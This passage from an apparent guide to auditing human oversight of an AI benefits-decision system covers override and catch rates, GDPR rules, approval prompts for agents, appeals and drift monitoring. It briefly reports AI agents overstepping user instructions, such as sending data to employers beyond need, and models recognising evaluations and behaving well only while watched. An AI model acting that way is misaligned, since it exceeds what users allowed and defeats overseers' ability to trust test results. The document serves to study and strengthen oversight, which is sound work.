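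In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails, for example by crashing halfway through a claim, or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the person also recognises wrong outputs that look normal and decides whether to override them. Synergy requires the person to override the system when it is wrong and rely on it when it is right, so that the two together do better than either alone.

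Suppose caseworkers without the system would make 700 mistakes a month: 250 wrongful refusals and 450 wrongful payments. The system alone makes 800, including 440 wrongful refusals. When caseworkers review the system's refusals, they correctly overturn 110 of the wrongful ones and mistakenly overturn 40 that were right.

| | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful payments | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
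| System alone | 440 | 360 | 800 |
| Caseworkers alone | 250 | 450 | 700 |
| System with caseworker review | 330 | 400 | 730 |

The caseworkers detect errors and improve on the system, but there is no synergy, because they would have made fewer mistakes without it. To get below 700 mistakes, they would have had to overturn fewer than ten of the correct refusals. This counts both kinds of mistake equally. If wrongful refusals are worse, the comparison favours the caseworkers working alone even more. The office may still prefer the system because it saves time, but then it should give that as the reason, not better decisions.

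Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into layers. Caseworkers check single decisions in real time, other staff look for patterns over weeks and can have the system retrained, and compliance officers enforce laws and contracts. The layers matter because some errors don't show up in a single file. If the system misreads the payslips of one large employer, 40 caseworkers might each see one odd claim, and only someone who compares the claims would find the cause.

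### Five difficult cases

A caseworker has 30 seconds per claim. Checking all 10,000 claims at that speed takes about 83 hours a month, roughly half a full-time job. Ten minutes per claim would take 1,667 hours, or about ten jobs. At 30 seconds, the caseworker can change the outcome but cannot know when to do so. Tracing responsibility then leads past the caseworker to whoever set the target. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare this to a drunk driver, who is responsible for a crash because of an earlier choice to drink. Here, somebody else made the earlier choice.

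Spending ten minutes each on only the 1,280 recommended refusals would take 213 hours, and nobody would be looking for wrongful payments. Overseers also seem to dislike checking everything quickly. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, which is under 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak, or to concentrate on borderline grades.

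Another reviewer may overrule the system but gets a worse appraisal for doing so. Sterz and colleagues distinguish pseudo-options from real but unattractive ones. Overruling is a real option here, so this reviewer has causal power, but the penalty undermines the reviewer's intentions. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who have to file a report after each override may let a bad output stand because they fear they can't justify the change. On their definition, the reviewer would still be morally responsible for the resulting mistakes. That seems harsh unless the manager who wrote the appraisal rules shares the blame, which their account allows. To find this problem, an auditor has to read the appraisal forms and measure how long it takes to agree and to disagree with the system. If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a ten-minute form, the office could require a short reason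 for a random sample of both kinds of decision.

When an expert agrees with every recommendation, the override rate (the share of recommendations that reviewers reverse) is zero. The expert may be approving them without checking, or the system may be right every time. The idea of tracking helps to tell these cases apart, because it concerns whether the expert would have disagreed if the recommendation had been wrong. To test that, the auditor needs cases in which the system is wrong. At the benefits office, 440 of the 1,280 refusals were mistakes, and an expert who agreed with every refusal approved all of them.

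An agent that asks for approval a hundred times a day interrupts its overseer about every five minutes. Each request, whether to open a file, query the wage database or write to an employer, may be reasonable. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) explains what can still go wrong, using Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's distinction between proximal reasons, such as the intention to send this letter now, and more distant ones, such as the plans the letter is supposed to serve. An agent can follow the proximal reasons perfectly and still fail to follow the distant ones. The overseer might approve a hundred polite letters without noticing that the agent now writes to every claimant's employer, even when a payslip would have settled the question. Asking for approval more often doesn't help. Gaube and colleagues doubt that real-time oversight is feasible for some multi-agent systems,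 and suggest building in limits before deployment. The office could block letters to employers by default, ask for approval only for those, and have someone read a week's complete log at a time.

An appeals desk that never reverses a decision gives claimants no control, because appealing can't change the outcome. Suppose caseworkers approve every recommendation the tool makes and 200 refused claimants appeal. If those who appeal are typical of everyone refused, about 69 of them are eligible, and more if eligible people are more likely to appeal. A desk that upholds all 200 refusals is therefore making many mistakes or not reviewing the cases. Colorado's new law tries to prevent this by requiring a reviewer who doesn't default to the tool's output. A desk that never reverses a decision could be right only if nearly all the original refusals were right. An auditor can check that by having experienced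 caseworkers decide a sample of the rejected appeals again.

### Real and token involvement in law

Since the GDPR took effect in 2018, European law has distinguished real from token human involvement in decisions. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Such decisions are lawful only if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. A refusal of benefits clearly has legal effects, so the office needs one of these exceptions if the refusal is based solely on automated processing. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a legal commentary, notes that even a simple if-then rule can count as automated processing, because the complexity of the software is irrelevant.

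European data protection authorities state in their guidelines that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "confirm". Human involvement must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply the system's output without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated.

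The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which declined to explain in detail how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had no effective protection, because SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the score and the bank would not have known how it was calculated.

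The ruling concerned two separate companies, but the benefits provider probably processes claims on the office's behalf, so courts might treat the office as the one that decides. Either way, if caseworkers follow the output almost every time without examining the file, the office probably needs a law that authorises automated refusals and protects claimants, even if the output is called a "recommendation".

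The UK has since written the test into its statutes. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), a section of the Data Protection Act on law enforcement that Parliament rewrote in 2025, defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The UK GDPR uses the same test for other organisations. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the test, consulted on draft guidance until 29 May 2026. According to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*, the draft requires someone trained to understand the system's logic, limits and risks to be involved before the decision takes effect, and occasional spot checks are not enough. Under the draft, human review on appeal therefore doesn't make an automated refusal a human decision, because it happens after the refusal has taken effect.

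Many organisations seem not to realise that they are leaving decisions entirely to automated systems. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean* reports that the ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and found that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions in recruitment. Many of them had described their tools as decision support, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

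The legal test, like the first two conditions of Sterz and colleagues, concerns the reviewer's authority and knowledge. It does little to measure whether the reviewer catches mistakes. A trained caseworker who studies every file for ten minutes and misses all 440 wrongful refusals would probably count as meaningfully involved.

### Green's argument against oversight rules

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that such rules can make things worse. His argument has roughly four premises and a conclusion:

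1. Governments require human oversight in order to protect people from flawed algorithms.
2. People are mostly unable to do what these rules expect of them. They accept wrong outputs and override right ones.
3. The rules therefore give little protection.
4. They also create a false sense of security, so that agencies adopt systems they could not otherwise justify, and vendors and agencies escape accountability when the systems do harm.
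5. So oversight rules legitimise flawed systems, and governments should not rely on them as the main safeguard.

The second premise is partly empirical. Sterz and colleagues call the evidence mixed and cite cases in which operators did catch a system's errors. Defenders of oversight can also argue that reviewers fail because employers give them 30 seconds per review, and that better conditions would fix this. Green can accept that and still ask the office to show that its caseworkers catch errors in the time they actually get.

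Partial protection counts in favour of the oversight rule only if the office would have used the system anyway. Someone might object to the third premise because, in the example above, the caseworkers save 110 people a month from a wrongful refusal. But if the promise of review persuaded the office to adopt the system, the right comparison is with the caseworkers alone, who wrongly refused 250 people a month. With the system and review, the number is 330, so the rule would have led to 80 more wrongful refusals a month.

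The argument therefore depends most on the fourth premise, which is hard to test because nobody can observe what agencies would have done without the rule. The British employers offer some support for it, since they treated a nominal human role as a reason to think the rules on automated decisions didn't apply to them. Gaube and colleagues also warn that organisations can shift the blame for failures onto individual overseers. But an agency under pressure to cut costs might adopt the same system without any reviewers if no law required them.

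Green would replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all. It could still propose human oversight, but it would have to show evidence that the oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could not adopt the system without approval.

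The public review could also become a formality, like a New York bias audit that has no consequences whatever the result. And it happens before the system is in use, so it can't help a claimant whose payslip the system misreads a year later. That person needs a caseworker or an appeals desk with the time and authority to correct the mistake. These replies don't refute Green's strongest point, that the office should not count its caseworkers as a safeguard until it has measured how many of the system's mistakes they catch.

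## Testing whether human oversight works

Most offices can already work out their caseworkers' override rate, because case software logs every recommendation that a caseworker changes. Suppose the benefits office's caseworkers reversed 64 of the month's 1,280 refusal recommendations, or 5%. Without knowing which 64 refusals they reversed, an auditor can't tell whether they think for themselves or almost never do.

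### One override rate, two kinds of reviewer

Of the 1,280 refusals, 440 are wrong. The table compares caseworkers who reverse 64 refusals at random with caseworkers who have some skill at spotting the wrong ones.

| | Some skill | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals reversed | 64 | 64 |
| Wrong refusals reversed | 48 of 440 (11%) | 22 of 440 (5%) |
| Correct refusals reversed | 16 of 840 (2%) | 42 of 840 (5%) |
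| Mistakes left in the month (800 without review) | 768 | 820 |

Reviewers' catch rate is the share of wrong refusals they reverse, and their undo rate is the share of correct refusals they reverse. Reviewers who choose at random have the same catch rate and undo rate, however often they override the system. The more the catch rate exceeds the undo rate, the better the reviewers can tell wrong refusals from correct ones.

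Random reversals add mistakes, because two in three refusals were correct. They reduce harm only if a wrongful refusal is more than 1.9 times as bad as a wrongful payment (42/22). The threshold is the same for paying everyone, because reversing refusals at random means paying some of the refused claimants without checking their claims.

Setting a target for overrides is therefore a bad idea. If the office told caseworkers to reverse at least 10% of refusals to avoid accusations of rubber-stamping, they could comply by reversing 128 at random, which would mean paying 44 eligible people and 84 ineligible ones.

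The override rate becomes useful once the auditor knows how many recommendations were wrong. Caseworkers who reversed 64 recommendations caught at most 64 of the 440 mistakes, or 15%.

### Finding out what reviewers miss

The office can estimate the catch rate by having experienced caseworkers decide some of the reviewed claims again, without seeing the system's recommendation or their colleague's decision. They start with the 64 reversals, of which about 48 were justified if the reviewers had some skill and about 22 if they chose at random. They then decide a random 200 of the 1,216 refusals that the reviewers let stand. If 65 of these turn out to be wrong, the reviewers missed about 395 mistakes that month, give or take 80. With 48 justified reversals, they caught between 9% and 13% of all the mistakes. This takes 264 fresh decisions.

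This works because the system makes so many mistakes. If only 13 of the 1,280 refusals were wrong, a sample of 200 would contain about two of them, too few to measure how often reviewers catch errors. The auditor would then have to plant errors by mixing in files with a known answer and a wrong recommendation. If reviewers catch 11 of 100 planted errors, their catch rate is probably between 6% and 19%. With 400 planted errors and the same rate, the range narrows to about 8% to 14%.

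Planted errors should copy mistakes that the system has made, such as reading a weekly payslip as a monthly one, because reviewers will spot an absurd mistake more easily. Staff should know that the office runs such tests, but not which files are planted. Someone has to remove the planted files before a letter or a payment goes out.

Reviewers can also record their own decision before the recommendation appears. The office then knows whether the recommendation changed their minds, and whether the change was for the better. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind with pathologists, who judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of the cells in an image. In 560 assessments, they switched from their first judgement to the AI's 67 times. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

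The paper counts those 38 cases as automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, and reports a rate of 7%. That is a share of all 560 assessments, including those in which the AI was right. The benefits office would want to know how often caseworkers abandon a correct judgment when the system is wrong, and that rate must be higher. Time pressure did not change the 7% rate, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

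Time logs are the easiest evidence to collect. If caseworkers spend a median of 20 seconds on 15-page files, they are not reading them, but a longer time is only weak evidence that they reviewed the files properly.

### Experts who follow wrong advice

Tests with planted errors have produced some alarming results among professionals. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with AI suggestions, 12 of 40 deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

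The main problem may be wrong advice itself, whether it comes from an AI or a person. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made participants less accurate under either label. A second caseworker's opinion could therefore also mislead the first, unless both decide separately.

Other research is less discouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave online crowd workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal will reoffend. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on their normal work, and the studies of this kind that did find bias had much weaker evidence for it. The survey suggests that many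 participants had no reason to check. That is plausible, but the radiologists were also doing their normal work, so the office has to test its caseworkers rather than assume that knowing benefit law makes them immune.

### Do people and AI together beat either alone?

The standard reference on how well people and AI work together is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The teams lost most in decision tasks and gained when they created content. When the AI was better than the people, the team usually did worse than the AI, and when the people were better, the team usually beat both. The overall loss disappeared in an analysis of only the studies from 2022 and 2023.

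In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested people on questions they could hardly answer themselves. In the first experiment, 192 participants each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could question OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and they knew it was right most of the time. Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model. The model was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time.

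The second experiment gave people far better conditions. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 such questions each. For each question, the freelancers read GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75% of the time, then spent about 20 minutes checking it online without using AI. Their accuracy was 73% to 74%. After their research they were more confident in the model's answers than before, even when the answers were wrong. The researchers suggest that people who expected the model to be right took any support for one of its claims as support for its conclusion. Ten others who only searched the web, without seeing the model's answer, also averaged 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 freelancers.

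Both models are old, and the questions had only two possible answers. But the result is a reason to doubt that caseworkers fail only because they lack time.

Reviews from 2026 are somewhat more favourable. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that in these reviews, clinicians with a language model do better on average than clinicians without one on several kinds of diagnosis, though the effects vary a lot and studies with unfavourable results may not have been published. Outperforming unaided clinicians is also a weaker result than synergy, by which Gaube and colleagues mean outperforming both the clinicians alone and the model alone.

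The benefits office could test this itself by having the same 1,000 claims decided by caseworkers alone, by the system alone, and by other caseworkers who see the system's recommendation. Experienced staff would then need to establish the right answer only for claims on which the decisions differ. When all three decisions agree, they are all right or all wrong, so those claims can't affect the comparison.

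### Approving an agent's next step

Reviewers of AI agents face a harder problem, because a harmless-looking step can complete a harmful plan. For example, an agent might copy a claimant's medical letters into a file called "summary" and later ask to send the summary to the claimant's employer. The office allows letters to employers, and the request doesn't mention illness.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how well people catch such requests. Each of 80 volunteers judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions, using one of four screens. The screens differed in how much they showed:

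| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

With the simplest screen, which resembles an ordinary approval prompt, people approved more than half of the unsafe requests. Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance, since the plausible range runs from 20 points better to 4 points worse. Neither worked well when the violation depended on a chain of several steps, as people approved 7 of 30 such requests with each screen.

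The volunteers also had an easier task than a real reviewer, because half of the requests were bad. Someone who has approved 300 legitimate requests in a row is probably less alert to the next one.

People who could set rules in advance did worse. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some decided whether to approve each action, some left the decisions to a model, and some first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

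The rule-writers blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions than people who approved each step. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put the decision off until the agent was working. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through. An auditor who checked only whether a human had approved each action would rate this group as almost perfect.

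Outside the laboratory, many people stop reading approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. Interviews with software workers in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and deadlines more than trust.

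People who turn on automatic approval can still be watching the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, turned on automatic approval more often than others and also interrupted the agent more often. Auditors of agents should therefore count interruptions as well as refused requests, and plant harmful steps to see whether either one stops them.

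### Remedies that helped and remedies that did not

Having the system explain its advice has a poor record as a remedy for over-reliance. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the harm. In another study, explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance if they make the answer much easier to check than to work out from scratch. For the benefits office, a link to the payslip that the system misread would probably help more than a fluent paragraph about income rules.

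The same paper cites research in which people relied less on wrong advice when they had to decide before seeing it. Requiring a first judgement may therefore reduce this reliance as well as test for it, though the office loses much of the time it hoped to save.

Recchia and colleagues tried several other remedies:

- Before some participants questioned the model, they showed them its best argument for each of the two answers. This did not raise accuracy overall, but it did in the cases where the model was wrong.
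- They offered some participants a £6 bonus linked to how well their questioning worked, with no significant effect.
- They gave half of the freelancers a list of research questions written by GPT-4 to help them check its answers. It didn't help, and in the first wave of the study people with the list did worse. Experts thought that only about 40% of the suggested questions were useful.

An office that makes reversing an AI's recommendation more work than accepting it will probably leave more mistakes uncorrected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong labels when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI.

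### How much review a reliability target needs

Reviewing everything is expensive, so an office may want to review only the claims on which the system is unsure. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, worked out how much review this takes. They had 16 AI systems each answer 750 questions about patients' records, for example whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system also stated its confidence. If the confidence is above a cutoff, the answer stands, and otherwise a clinician decides. Let e be the share of answers that go to a clinician, a the share of the remaining answers that are right, and h the share of the clinician's decisions that are right. Then

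reliability = (1 − e) × a + e × h

Each system's confidence cutoff was chosen on half of the cases and checked on the other half. To reach 76% reliability with statistical confidence, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had to refer 39.2% of cases for review, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 had to refer 29.6%. The two were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but Sonnet 5's confidence scores better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gave only five different confidence values, had to refer every case. When the target was 85%, every system had to refer more than 90% of cases.

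No clinician reviewed anything in this study. The researchers assumed that h was 90%, so no system could exceed 90% reliability however much review it got. They also calculated how low h could go before a result failed, which was 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4.

The benefits office can measure h itself. Caseworkers with the modest skill shown in the earlier table decide 872 of the 1,280 refusals correctly, so h is 68%, compared with 65.6% for the system alone. Suppose the office wants 80% of these decisions to be right. If h were 90%, it would have to review about 59% of the refusals when picking them at random, and fewer if the system's confidence were informative. With the measured h, even reviewing every refusal would get only 68% right. The office should therefore measure its reviewers' accuracy before it calculates how many reviewers it needs.

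### Appeals

The claimant's control depends on whether a wrong refusal gets corrected. Offices usually report how many people appeal and how many win, but these figures have the same weakness as the override rate. An appeals desk that reverses 40% of the refusals it reviews may be thorough, or the first decisions may have been poor.

Suppose the caseworkers let 1,216 refusals stand, of which 392 are wrong. Of the people refused, 150 appeal, including 90 who are eligible. The appeals desk reverses 60 refusals, all correctly. The appeal rate is 12% and the reversal rate is 40%. The desk corrects 60 of the 90 wrong refusals it reviews, which is far better than the caseworkers did. But only 15% of the 392 wrongly refused people get their money, because 302 never appeal. Even if the desk made no mistakes, only 30 more people would get their money. Clearer letters and easier forms could help many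 more by leading more eligible people to appeal.

Time to correction should run from the refusal to the day the money arrives. The median for the 60 successful appeals might be 45 days, but this leaves out the 332 wrongly refused people who were never paid. An office could also improve its median by rejecting complicated appeals without reading them. A more honest measure is the share of all wrongly refused people who were paid within 30 days and within 90 days. If 15 of the 60 were paid within 30 days and the rest within 90, those shares are 4% and 15%.

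To get these figures, the auditor can take a random sample of refusals at least three months old, have experienced caseworkers decide them again, and look up what happened in the cases that were wrongly refused. The office should then pay anyone it still owes. The auditor should also compare groups, because if eligible people who are refused in group B appeal half as often as those in group A, wrongful refusal rates that were equal before appeals become unequal afterwards.

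### Do users still decide for themselves?

Users of the office's public chatbot make their own decisions after talking to it, which raises a different question of whether it supports them in doing so. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure this for AI assistants. It tested 25 models on six behaviours: asking clarifying questions, respecting the user's values, correcting false beliefs, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning, and keeping social boundaries. For each behaviour, a language model wrote 500 messages from fictional users, and a second model marked the replies against a list of faults.

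Average scores ranged from 24% for asking clarifying questions to 42% for respecting values. Newer models were not reliably better. Several versions of Claude 3.5 scored around 90% for declining to act as a user's partner or close friend, but the Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5% for leaving important decisions to the user, and xAI's averaged 17.8%.

The marking was reasonable for a subject on which people disagree, since the AI marker agreed with the average human rating better than individual human raters agreed with one another. Deciding what counts as support is a larger difficulty, because an experienced user may find a clarifying question annoying and some people may want an AI companion. Each test also covers a single reply, while people may come to depend on an assistant over months. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to treat the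 scores as a target. For the benefits office, the clarifying questions matter most, because a chatbot that doesn't ask how someone is paid can't tell whether they should apply.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, looked at real conversations instead. It used Claude to rate 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, without anyone reading them, for three risks: that the user would come away with false beliefs, hand moral judgements to the AI, or let it make personal decisions for them. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, which includes the AI confirming a user's delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risk appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

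Signs that the harm had happened were rarer still. In 0.048% of conversations the user seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, and in 0.018% the user had done something that did not fit their values, such as sending a message the AI had written and regretting it. These are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets following advice may never return to say so.

Users gave a thumbs-up to the risky conversations more often than to the average one. A satisfaction survey is therefore a poor test of whether people keep control, and it could even give higher scores to a chatbot that takes over. The office could instead run an experiment with 400 people it knows are eligible. Half would use the chatbot and half would read a leaflet, and then each would decide whether they would apply. If 40 chatbot users and 20 leaflet readers wrongly decided not to, then out of every ten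 eligible people who used the chatbot, it would be discouraging one who would have decided to apply after reading the leaflet.

### When the system is better than its reviewers

Some people doubt that human oversight will matter for long, because as systems improve, reviewers will know less than the system they review and their corrections will do more harm than good. The arithmetic supports this. Suppose a new version of the benefits system still recommends 1,280 refusals, but only 13 are wrong. Caseworkers with the same catch rate of 11% and undo rate of 2% would correct one or two wrongful refusals and pay about 24 ineligible people. Their review would then be worth having only if a wrongful refusal were at least about 17 times as bad as a wrongful payment.

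Reviewers may also get worse. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that using AI agents wears down the attention and skills people need to oversee them. They build on Bainbridge's 1983 point about industrial automation, that operators who rarely have to act lose the skills they need when the machine meets something difficult and they have to step in. Theirs is a position paper that collects evidence from other studies and tests nothing new, but the effect is plausible for someone like a caseworker who hasn't decided a claim unaided for two years.

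This is a strong objection to having a person check every case. Recchia and colleagues add that people in an earlier experiment with more encouraging results probably did well because they knew things the model didn't, and that this advantage shrinks as models learn more. In their own study, many of the people who caught the model's errors did so by getting it to contradict itself, which won't work on a system that is consistently wrong.

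It is a weaker argument against testing the reviewers, since the office can only learn through a test when review has started to do harm. Planting errors in test files also still works when the system is better than the staff, because the auditor writes the file and knows the answer. This method would fail for tasks where nobody can establish the right answer, such as judging a research plan that no human expert fully understands. The right answer to a benefit claim can be established, and a caseworker can still do things that the system may not be able to, such as phoning the employer.

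An office can also slow reviewers' loss of skill. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend rotating reviewers and giving them work that keeps up their expertise. The benefits office could send caseworkers a random 2% of claims, or 200 a month, without the system's recommendation. This would keep the caseworkers in practice and give the office an up-to-date measure of how well they decide claims without the system.

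## Monitoring a system after it is deployed

Suppose the benefits office passes its audit in March with a wrongful refusal rate of 5%, under the 6% threshold. The auditor also measures how many of the system's mistakes the caseworkers catch. By September, even with the same software, the wrongful refusal rate could exceed 6% and the caseworkers could be catching too few mistakes.

### Why a passed audit expires

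The mix of claimants can change. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the system wrongly refuses 20% of eligible people who work for cash and 3% of everyone else. If a factory closes and the share of cash workers among eligible claimants rises from 10% to 30%, the overall wrongful refusal rate rises from 4.7% to 8.1%, even though the system is unchanged. The rules can also change, so that a payslip that proved eligibility last month no longer does. Both are forms of drift: statisticians call a change in the mix of cases covariate shift, and a change in the right answer to the same case concept shift.

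The system itself can also change, since the provider may replace the underlying model or rewrite its instructions. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that systems built on language models can drift in more ways than older prediction software, because the documents they search, the tools they call and their rules for refusing requests can all change. An office that records only the model's version number would miss most of these changes.

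People also find new uses. If caseworkers start asking the system to assess housing claims, the March audit says nothing about those.

Finally, some models may behave differently when they detect a test. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites cases in which models recognised that they were being evaluated. A good score on an auditor's invented claims might therefore be a poor guide to how a system handles real ones. Live monitoring can avoid this problem if the office picks claims to re-examine at random after the system has answered them, because nothing in a claim could then have marked it as a test.

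### NIST's six categories

For their report, AI 800-4, Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in 2025 with staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. They sorted what they heard and read into six categories of monitoring. The third column of this table shows where the four domains of an audit of the benefits office would fit.

| Category | Question | Domain at the benefits office | Some of the difficulties practitioners reported |
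|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Decision quality | Drift is hard to detect, and right answers arrive late or never |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | All four, through the logs | Logs are scattered across separate systems |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent and useful to people? | Human control | Little research on how people and AI systems influence each other |
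| Security | Can it withstand attacks and misuse? | Privacy, when outsiders try to extract data | Models may behave well only while someone is watching |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and policies? | Privacy and fairness, as legal duties | The rules are complex and keep changing |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Fairness, as the effect on whole groups | Harm spread thinly over thousands of people may not show up in any single report |

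None of the six categories is specifically for fairness or privacy. Vadlamani and colleagues, who turn the categories into types of audit, put legal requirements on fairness and privacy under compliance, and discriminatory outcomes under large-scale impacts. If an office gave each category to a different team, it could easily have no team monitoring the gap between groups A and B.

The report records what practitioners find difficult but doesn't tell them what to do. Workshop participants complained that they had no standards to monitor against, and one said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." They also wanted thresholds that would trigger a review. NIST's summary, *New Report*, lists how often to monitor and how monitoring relates to auditing among the open questions.

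### Checking every week

How often to monitor a system depends on statistics as well as budget. Suppose experienced caseworkers re-examine 100 random refusals a week. In the month of the audit, 440 of the 1,280 refusals were wrong, or 34.4%. Every Friday, the office tests whether the week's share of wrong refusals is higher than 34.4%, and raises an alarm if a share that high would occur by chance less than 5% of the time if the error rate had not changed.

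If nothing changes, each test has a 95% chance of raising no alarm. The chance that all 52 tests in a year raise no alarm is 0.95^52, or about 7%. So the office has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in the year, and should expect two or three. After the second, people will probably stop taking the alarms seriously.

In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) ran a standard test at the 5% level on real scores, repeating it after every new observation. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed, and in 67% on a second dataset. In 16 of 60 runs with a real change, it raised an alarm before the change happened.

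Factories have used control charts for this problem since the 1920s. The office would plot the weekly share of wrong refusals and draw a line three standard deviations above the normal level. For 100 cases, one standard deviation is about 4.7 percentage points, so 49 wrong refusals in a week would trigger an alarm. If the data follow a bell curve, a chart with such lines above and below the normal level gives a false alarm about once in 370 checks, or about once every seven years with weekly checks.

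This kind of chart is slow to detect moderate changes. If the share of wrong refusals rose to 45%, the office would have only about a 24% chance of finding 49 or more in any given week, so the alarm would take about four weeks on average. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart is quicker because it adds up each week's excess over the normal level, minus a small allowance, and resets to zero whenever the total turns negative. Both kinds of chart assume that the normal level was measured correctly and doesn't change. That assumption can fail for agents that learn or whose users adapt to them.

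### Betting against "all is well"

An e-value is a newer way to keep a running score of the evidence, and it's easiest to understand as a bet. Here, "all is well" means that at most 34.4% of refusals are wrong. An auditor who doubts this starts with an imaginary £1 and bets all of it on each re-examined refusal in turn.

The auditor suspects that the share has risen to 45%. For each result, the payout is the chance of that result if the auditor is right, divided by its chance if all is well:

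- if the refusal was wrong, the money is multiplied by 0.45/0.344, or 1.31;
- if the refusal was right, it is multiplied by 0.55/0.656, or 0.84.

This is a fair bet if 34.4% of refusals are wrong, because the average multiplier is then 0.344 × 1.31 + 0.656 × 0.84, which is 1 apart from rounding. If fewer are wrong, the auditor loses money on average. Each multiplier is an e-value, meaning it can't be negative and averages at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true, which here is that at most 34.4% of refusals are wrong. The auditor starts with £1, and multiplying it by each multiplier in turn gives the auditor's money so far. After one wrong refusal the auditor has £1.31, after a right one £1.10, and after another wrong one £1.44.

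The auditor raises the alarm when the money reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable chance of ever raising a false alarm. For an α of 5%, that's £20.

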